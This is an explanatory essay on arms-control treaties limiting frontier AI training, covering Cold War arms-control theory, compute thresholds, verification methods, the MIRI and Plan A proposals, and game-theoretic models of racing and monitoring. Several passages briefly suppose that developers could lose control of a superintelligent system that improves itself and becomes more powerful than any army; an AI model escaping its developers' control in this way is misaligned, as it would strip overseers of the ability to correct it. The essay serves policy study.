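# The purposes of arms-control treaties on frontier AI development

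## What arms control is, and what a treaty on AI training would limit

An arms-control treaty on frontier AI would be an agreement between states to limit the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. No such treaty exists, but Baker's *International law and advanced AI* (2024) reports that by mid-2024 OpenAI had raised the possibility of binding international rules, and Pope Francis and the Elders, a group of former politicians, had gone further and called for a treaty. Many proposals since then borrow from nuclear arms control, so it helps to know what the founders of arms control wanted it to do.

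### Cooperation between potential enemies

The classic definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They described arms control as essentially "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". The cooperation was meant to reduce the likelihood of a war that neither side wants, limit the destruction if war comes anyway, and reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it. Michael Krepon, in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), calls this the most widely used definition and lists several others that are largely forgotten.

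Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* points out that even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin made the stronger claim that the two had major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people expected the sharpest conflict. Their main worry was surprise attack. If whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage, a state that would prefer peace may attack because it expects the other to attack, and the other, seeing the preparations, has the same reason to hurry. Both would be safer if each could protect its forces from a first strike, even if they neither liked nor trusted each other.

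Arms control differs from disarmament. Disarmers regard weapons as the main cause of war and want fewer of them. Advocates of arms control treat the number of weapons as a means, not an end. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, note that arms control could even lead states to agree to increases in some categories of weapons, if the increases made a crisis less dangerous. Schelling similarly wrote in a 1961 article, *The Future of Arms Control*, that it was not clear that the level of armament would always fall.

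The historian Francis Gavin criticizes this theory in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). He finds that Schelling was advising President Kennedy on how to coerce the Soviet Union with nuclear risk at about the time he was writing about how to reduce that risk. Gavin also thinks that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplistic history of arms races. The second criticism matters for AI because much of the case for a treaty assumes that rivals can drive each other into a race that neither wants.

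### Kinds of agreement

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts arms-control agreements by the point in a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation rules keep a technology from spreading. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. A ban forbids a weapon but not the underlying technology, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines does. Numerical limits let each side keep a weapon up to a ceiling. New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Rules on use govern what armies may do in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but did not stop states from making and storing them.

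Confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary, make misunderstanding less likely without limiting any capability. One example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

Each kind has a possible counterpart for AI. States could restrict exports of the chips that AI needs, or agree to keep AI out of particular military roles. They could also commit to notifying each other before training an advanced system, which Baker lists among possible confidence-building measures. Rules on use are the simplest option. They can forbid harmful applications, but they don't address a system that malfunctions, or that its developers can no longer control, in a permitted application. This is one reason some proposals cover the development of the model.

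### Training runs and the counting of computation

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data and adjusts the parameters until the model performs better. A training run is the computation that produces a model this way or substantially improves one.

The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. It is easy to confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰. At that rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy roughly 5,300 such chips for a week, and a run of 10²⁶ would occupy 53,000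 of them for ten weeks. (Real runs need more, since chips do not sustain their peak speed.)

A treaty would ideally prohibit dangerous AI, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that people understand the dangers too poorly to write such a rule. A limit on training computation would stand in for that rule. Heim and Koessler defend using computation this way because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The limit is also practical because a developer can estimate the total computation before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the computers, can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

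The chips also help because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Data and algorithms have no comparable bottleneck, and anyone can copy them.

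A compute threshold is an amount of computation, in FLOP, above which a set of rules applies to a training run. The choice of threshold is separate from the choice of rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. Neither measure prohibited any training run. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds, but only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely.

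A treaty could instead prohibit training runs above a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The prohibition would begin at a tenth of the computation that triggers the European paperwork requirements.

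Even a strict ceiling would not stop AI progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models of any permitted size. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore also restricts research that would make the threshold less effective.

The count also leaves out inference, the computation done when someone uses the finished model. This is a growing problem because much of what a model can do now depends on inference. A developer can get better answers without further training by having a model make many attempts at a problem or reason at greater length. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough computation at inference. If that is right, two models on the same side of a threshold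 could differ greatly in what they can do. Ansari therefore keeps training thresholds as a preliminary screen but considers them insufficient alone.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as training. Developers usually begin with one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine the result. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because refinement took little computation when they wrote, usually around 1% of the pre-training total. A recital of the AI Act also includes refinement and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Without a shared definition, two governments acting in good faith and with full access to the same project could disagree about whether it had exceeded the limit.

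### Declaring and monitoring a run

If the parties agree on a threshold and on how to count, each still needs a way to know what the other is doing. Most schemes begin with declarations. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), organisations that own or use large computing clusters would report, in confidence, what they own and what they use it for. For a training run, the declaration would cover the model's parameters, the data, the code, and records such as intermediate results that a checker could test.

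Monitoring is the work of finding out whether the declarations are correct and complete. The first step is to leave out every computer too small to support a large run, which spares ordinary owners and saves the inspectors' time. For the rest, Koopmanschap and Barten collect a range of methods from existing proposals:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in data centres
- measurements of power use and network traffic
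- repeating a declared computation to check the report against the result
- searching for clusters that nobody declared, by satellite and through informants.

Some of the more ambitious tools, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of compliance, do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten also separate these technical mechanisms from an agreement's rules and from its institution for resolving disputes and penalising violations. This separation is useful because a camera or a repeated computation yields evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and the accused state may dispute that decision.

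### The position in December 2026

No treaty limits the training of frontier AI, and nuclear arms control, the main historical model for one, has weakened. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without legally binding limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in more than half a century. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to observe the central limits informally for another year and received no formal reply. The Trump administration wanted a new treaty that also covered China's growing arsenal, but China declined to take part. In November, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, still saw no basis for early nuclear disarmament talks among the three countries, the state broadcaster RT reported in *Рябков* (2026).

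There has been more movement on AI. The United States and China have begun to talk, and The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that Russia was discussing with both countries a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Such a commitment would govern the use of AI without limiting any training runs in the three countries.

### Two purposes

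People who favour a treaty on AI training can want it for different reasons.

A treaty whose purpose is restraint is mainly meant to keep great powers from racing, that is, from developing AI faster or less carefully than they would if they did not fear a rival's progress. It works to the extent that the parties hold back. Verification matters because neither party will hold back for long without evidence that the other is doing so.

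On the procedural view, the main purpose of a treaty is to give rivals a shared vocabulary and procedures for disputes about compliance. It can work even if the parties keep competing and accusing each other, as long as they can argue about the same evidence in the same terms.

The classical aims of arms control allow for both restraint and the prevention of misunderstandings. Reducing the costs and risks of an arms competition is close to the restraint purpose, and Schelling and Halperin wrote of assuring an enemy that its restraint would be met with restraint. But a war that neither side wants can begin when one side misreads the other. The passages that Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) include joint efforts to prevent false alarms and misunderstandings, which need not remove any weapons. Larsen and Wirtz count better communication among the possible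 benefits of negotiation itself.

A treaty can serve both purposes, and its supporters usually hope it will, but one can survive without the other, as the last years of New START illustrate. The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Yet six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still keeping to its central limits. If Lavrov was right, the restraint had outlasted the procedures, though by then the United States had gone more than five years without an inspection to check his claim.

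## The argument for a treaty that stops a race

The case for a treaty of restraint starts from a claim about why states race. In outline it runs:

1. Each state races because it fears that its rival will.
2. Each would prefer mutual restraint.
3. Verification can show each state that the restraint is mutual.
4. So a treaty with adequate verification can end the race.

Schelling and Halperin's worry about surprise attack followed the same pattern. The AI version usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, because the fear of coming second is greatest there. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates the fear with invented numbers. Suppose the United States could build a superintelligence now and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it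 regards as equally disastrous. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk. A treaty that brought the 20% below 10% would give the same government a reason to hold back.

### Two games

The claim that each side would prefer mutual restraint is ambiguous. It may mean only that each side prefers mutual restraint to a race in which both take part, or that each prefers it to every other outcome, including racing while the rival holds back. Game theory has a standard model for each case, and the argument works in only one of them.

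In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing alone. In this table, and the next, A's payoff comes first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each if both had restrained. Verification alone doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B was restraining, A would still get more by racing.

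A trust dilemma is better known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It differs from the table above in a single number, the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 12 to 2:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are from Katzke and Futerman, whose table is a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first. A's best choice is now to match B, restraining if B restrains and racing if B races. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, so the problem is to get from the bad outcome, where both race, to the good one, where both restrain.

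If *p* is the probability that B restrains, A expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. That threshold is low, but it depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 9 and A gets −20 if it holds back while B races. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint, so this is still a trust dilemma, but A should hold back only if it is more than 95% sure that B will too. Verification therefore has to be better when a state stands to lose more from being overtaken by its rival.

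A treaty can also work in a prisoner's dilemma if it changes the payoffs. In the first table, racing alone brings 2 more than mutual restraint, so the expected penalty for cheating must exceed 2. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. With a large enough penalty, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is already a trust dilemma. They accept the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes winning hardly worthwhile. A rival that saw it coming might attack before the project was finished. The developers might also lose control of the system, which would be more powerful than any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage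 over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could endanger the democracy they meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this critique addresses only one argument for racing. It has less force against someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy and strengthen every country that uses it well. They also accept that a state can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A limit on computation doesn't cleanly separate these two goals, because an ordinary commercial model and a step towards superintelligence may need training runs of the same size.

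### Reassurance and deterrence

People who say that a treaty would deter a race may mean either of two mechanisms. Reassurance removes the motive to race, because a state that raced only out of fear can stop once it sees that its rival has stopped. Deterrence threatens a response to any breach, such as sanctions or an attack on data centres, so that even a state that still wants to race would lose more than it gains.

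Reassurance is enough in a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma requires deterrence. Since no government can be certain how its rival ranks the outcomes, a cautious treaty designer will want both. Scher and colleagues call assurance a key aim of their draft treaty, and in their notes on its enforcement article they call deterrence core to its effectiveness.

Reassurance and deterrence require different evidence. To reassure B, A has to show that it has no forbidden project anywhere, even in places nobody has searched. To deter A, B has to be able to find any such project early enough to respond and with enough confidence to act.

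A treaty's purposes can also conflict. Inspectors who learn where a country keeps its AI chips also learn where to attack them. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. But a government that suspected its rival of looking for a pretext to attack would find little reassurance in this.

### A halt: the MIRI draft

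Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. They think developers are not on course to make such a system safe, so they want to halt its development until someone knows how, possibly for decades. The main limits are:

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
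| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Developers had already trained models with more than the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set an even lower limit on further training because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴, and the developers of many had published the parameters. Published models can't be recalled, so the treaty would forbid anyone to improve them much.

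The limit on unmonitored chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, the most that a cluster could contain without monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A group could therefore use hidden chips to break the approval rule fairly easily, but the time needed would discourage a prohibited run. States would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory and move it into a declared facility.

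For runs that need approval, the developer would hand over the training code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to consent in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for systems such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run four years from now would accomplish as much as a run 81 times its size today, and the ceiling would lose most of its effect. To verify the research ban, inspectors would interview scientists and track where they work, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

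An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Either country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection, so each country could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

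The article on "Protective Actions" is meant to provide deterrence. If sanctions and other pressure fail, a party may sabotage a rival's project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the parties agree in advance not to retaliate against measured action of this kind. It is doubtful that a nuclear power would keep that promise, or that another would risk attacking it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, but by then an attack might be too late.

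Leaving the treaty would also be difficult. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would also remain open to attack if it then tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons.

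### A slowdown: Plan A

The best-known alternative to a halt is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends the plan through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan's stated purpose is restraint, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the recommendation of a deal among the major powers "to avoid a dangerous race to superintelligence".

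Under Plan A, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found. The chips would go into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect, and all new training would stop in the meantime.

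AI development resumes after a long negotiation, under what the plan calls Total Research Transparency. Companies at the frontier must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the parameters secret so that hidden projects and terrorists can't use them. The two countries cap capability and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AIs are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use these AIs to work on making stronger ones safe. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a deal that would let each country take its time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

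The plan deters withdrawal through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each government destroys its own centres there because it expects its rival to seize them. A state that leaves the deal therefore loses much of the computing power it would have raced with. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, makes the whole building programme conditional on both this mechanism and the verification being reliable. If they aren't, the race resumes with many more computers than before.

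The Plan A team has some sympathy for simply halting development, an option it calls Plan S, but doubts that a halt would last. The START treaties fell apart after about thirty years, and a halt that collapsed could lead to a worse race than the present one. A longer deal also gives a hidden project more time, though team members disagreed about the estimates that determine how much time it would need. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about this. The team therefore prefers to make progress under supervision while the deal holds. MIRI responds that nobody yet knows how to supervise that progress safely. This disagreement is more about how hard AI is to control than about how states behave.

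### How much of the race is due to fear

Both designs assume that the main powers would slow down if they stopped fearing each other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) dispute this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They think the United States and China are racing because they want different world orders and AI gives them power to shape the one they want. In their view, an inspection might calm a government's fears about a particular data centre, but it wouldn't change that ambition.

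McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, stress the gains from being ahead, which include a stronger economy, better health care and a more effective army. Many of these gains would be worth having even without competition from China. AI companies also have their own reasons to hurry, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading ones to oppose Plan A strongly.

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, some of the American fear is mistaken, and reassurance should be easy. But if the American government hurries when its rival isn't trying to get there first, it may have motives other than fear. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is about the gains from winning.

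These points limit what a treaty could achieve by reassurance, but they don't refute the argument. Nobody has measured how much faster and less careful the fear of a rival makes AI development. If the effect is small, two fully reassured governments would go on developing AI at nearly the present pace, and a treaty that held them to a slower one would require them to give up progress they want for reasons other than rivalry.

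### Whether the leader would prefer restraint

The tables above treat the two sides as equals, but the United States and China are not equal. McBride and Thierer object mainly that the United States leads in AI and would be foolish to restrict itself, since others would use the time to catch up or overtake it. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China favours international rules because they would give it this chance.

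The objection holds, for example, if mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, winning the race 20 and losing it 0, and the leader puts its chance of winning at 80%. Racing is then worth 16 to the leader and 4 to the laggard, so the laggard wants a treaty and the leader doesn't, however good the inspections are.

The calculation changes if the race might end in disaster for both sides, through war or loss of control. If disaster is as bad as defeat, its probability has to exceed 37.5% before the leader prefers restraint. If disaster scores −100, the threshold falls to about 5%. Different assumptions about how bad and how likely disaster is explain much of the disagreement between the two camps. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would cede the American lead, but the disaster they fear is human extinction, and they think even a 10% chance of it should persuade any government. McBride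 and Thierer consider such fears exaggerated. If they're right about the danger, their conclusion about the treaty is reasonable, at least for a leader that expects to stay ahead.

The United States might not stay ahead for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if it stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Dodge and Hochberg put more weight on Western control over chips and the machines that make them, and cite estimates that this advantage will have a half-life of five to ten years. They want the United States to use those years to deny China the technology. One could equally conclude that the leader should negotiate while it still has something to offer. Plan A leans that way, arguing that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead.

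Even two governments that feared disaster could fail to agree on terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Alexander largely agrees that Plan A would appeal to Beijing, saying that an enforced tie would suit China because it is currently losing.

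Suppose, using the same numbers, that the two sides can divide the 20 points from restraint however they like. Without any risk of disaster, the leader will insist on at least 16 and the laggard on at least 4, so the only possible bargain gives each side what it would expect from racing. With a 10% risk of a disaster that scores −100, racing is worth 4.4 to the leader and −6.4 to the laggard, and many bargains would leave both better off. Friedman is right that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what, but a greater danger widens the range of bargains that both sides would accept.

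But the two governments would have to see the danger. Plan A stipulates that America makes wise decisions and that other countries behave as they would in reality. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American politicians would share the project's view of AI by 2028, as the story requires. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

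### Whether restraint would favour the cheat

A leader might accept equal restraint but refuse a treaty that only their own country would obey. Dodge and Hochberg argue that courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet record on arms control. The comparison with Versailles is weaker than it looks because, as they say, the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to act, so better inspections would not have helped.

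*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, the Washington think tank where Thierer works, offers two other precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and built ships without regard to the limits, after the other signatories had spent years designing their fleets around them. The Soviet Union remained in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

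R Street blames both failures on difficult verification and weak consequences for defecting. That fits the Soviet case, as the convention had no inspection system, but it fits the Japanese case less well, because battleships are hard to hide and Japan left openly. An AI treaty would need good monitoring to detect secret violations like the Soviet Union's, and serious consequences for leaving to deter open withdrawal like Japan's. MIRI's withdrawal terms and Plan A's foreign data centres are meant to deter withdrawal. They go well beyond anything in the naval treaty, and a great power might not agree to them.

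The critics' strongest point about monitoring comes from McBride and Thierer, who expect that inspectors would need to examine models, data and proprietary code in depth, and that neither governments nor companies would let them. The MIRI draft does require much of this access, including all the code and data for every monitored run. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

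That is a good reason not to base a treaty on how people use AI. It is less of a problem for a limit on training, where inspectors have to find chips and establish how long they ran. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on knowing where the chips go. They want strict export controls to keep the chips from China, and they report that the present controls work badly, citing men charged in Singapore over servers that contained restricted chips and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Both the treaty and the export controls will struggle unless governments fix these leaks, and fixing them would reduce one of the main obstacles to a treaty.

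A better algorithm could undermine a treaty more than smuggling could. In a discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that researchers would probably learn to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and proposed that American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories and keep new discoveries from spreading. Another replied that both governments would then have the algorithm, and that either could run it in secret. Inspectors would then have almost nothing to count, and restraint would depend on each government's own fear of superintelligence.

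### When talks turn into limits

R Street also objects to how a treaty might come about. It welcomes talks between Washington and Beijing, but warns that productive talks can drift into binding constraints, which weaken the party that honours them. R Street thinks the risk is greater when finance officials lead the delegation, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to do for the Americans, because they may want commitments and metrics to announce at a summit and lack the expertise to judge them.

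Some advocates of a treaty do hope for such a progression. Scher and colleagues openly propose to begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to the full prohibition as political support grows. But each stage would need the consent of both governments. A state that has agreed to a hotline can still refuse a ceiling on training, although refusal may become more awkward once officials on both sides have spent years negotiating.

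R Street recommends only crisis communication, voluntary norms and a common understanding about military uses of AI, on the model of the Cold War hotline. It favors these measures because they would not constrain American development, which also means they would do little to slow a race.

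## How long a treaty could deter secret training

A treaty can deter cheating only if each side would discover it in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time each side would have during a pause in AI development and finds that it shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries comply. Both keep adding computers, so a secret project that starts later can use more of them.

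Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower begins six months behind. Either country can break the agreement in secret, and the other will restart its own programme if it finds out.

### How a follower catches up

Capability in the model is an index, *F*. It is 0 when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Its speed at any moment is

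*dF/dt* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is its total computing power, *x* is the share that goes into making AI more capable, and φ(*F*) is the productivity of research. Productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1 because better AI helps with the research. The square root means that four times as much computing only doubles the speed. *K* doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year.

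The follower also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If *a* is the speed of its own research and *G* is the gap in capability, its total speed is

*a* + δ*G*

with δ at 10.6% a month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, but one that has nearly drawn level must do most of the work itself. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

This is why a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If *a* were constant, the catch-up time would be

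*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

Without diffusion, *T* would equal the original lead of six months. When diffusion contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, *T* is twice as long.

The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit these figures, so the 81% is not independent evidence of how much China learns from American work. In the simpler version with constant speeds, an eight-month lead would imply 58% and a four-month lead would imply 94%.

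### The response window

During the pause the gap stays the same, but the time needed to close it does not:

| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch the halted leader | Findings per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme, which the main example sets at zero. The leader has to detect the project within the window, so detection that is fast enough at first can later be too slow. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late if it began at month 12.

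The model treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen level, which is debatable. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead while the leader waits out all 36 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches *F* = 1 first, in month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it against the leader immediately. The follower gains much less by cheating if all that matters is who finishes first.

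### Enough monitoring at an acceptable price

Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the outcome. If both restrain themselves or both race, each can expect half the value of control. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both restrain themselves, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. After subtracting the costs of development and delay, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. If one country races undetected while the other restrains itself, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

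This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would cheat if nothing stopped it. The penalty for getting caught is that the rival restarts and the cheat receives the 1 from a race instead of 3.2. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month when there is something to find, the chance of missing the project throughout a window of *w* months is exp(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

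exp(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1

which is the same as *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*, since 0.383 is the logarithm of 2.2/1.5. If the window halves, the treaty needs twice as much monitoring.

The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. A treaty gives each of them a payoff 1.5 higher than a race would, and each unit of monitoring lowers that payoff by 27, so neither will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than the treaty raised it, so both would rather race.

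A treaty can deter cheating in this sense even if cheating would usually go undetected. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring has a 32% chance of finding a secret project within the twelve-month window. A country complies because the risk of ending up in a race cancels out the expected gain from cheating. A 90% chance of detection would require *m* = 0.192, about three and a half times the most that either country will accept. The treaty might therefore deter a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but it gives little reassurance to a government that doubts that its rival reasons this way.

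Meeting both bounds does not guarantee cooperation. A country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even under the treaty.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
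| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. Doubling the price of monitoring prevents an agreement, because the countries would then pay for at most 0.0278 findings a month but would need 0.0319 on the first day. Halving the price makes the agreement last much longer. The bounds still have not met at month 31.8, when the follower no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

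The follower's safety researchers learn half as fast as the leader's, but a treaty could require the follower to match the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe under a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% chance of catastrophe in the game, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat, and monitoring is worth more to both. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the treaty would still last longer than in the original example unless this raised the price of monitoring by more than 27%.

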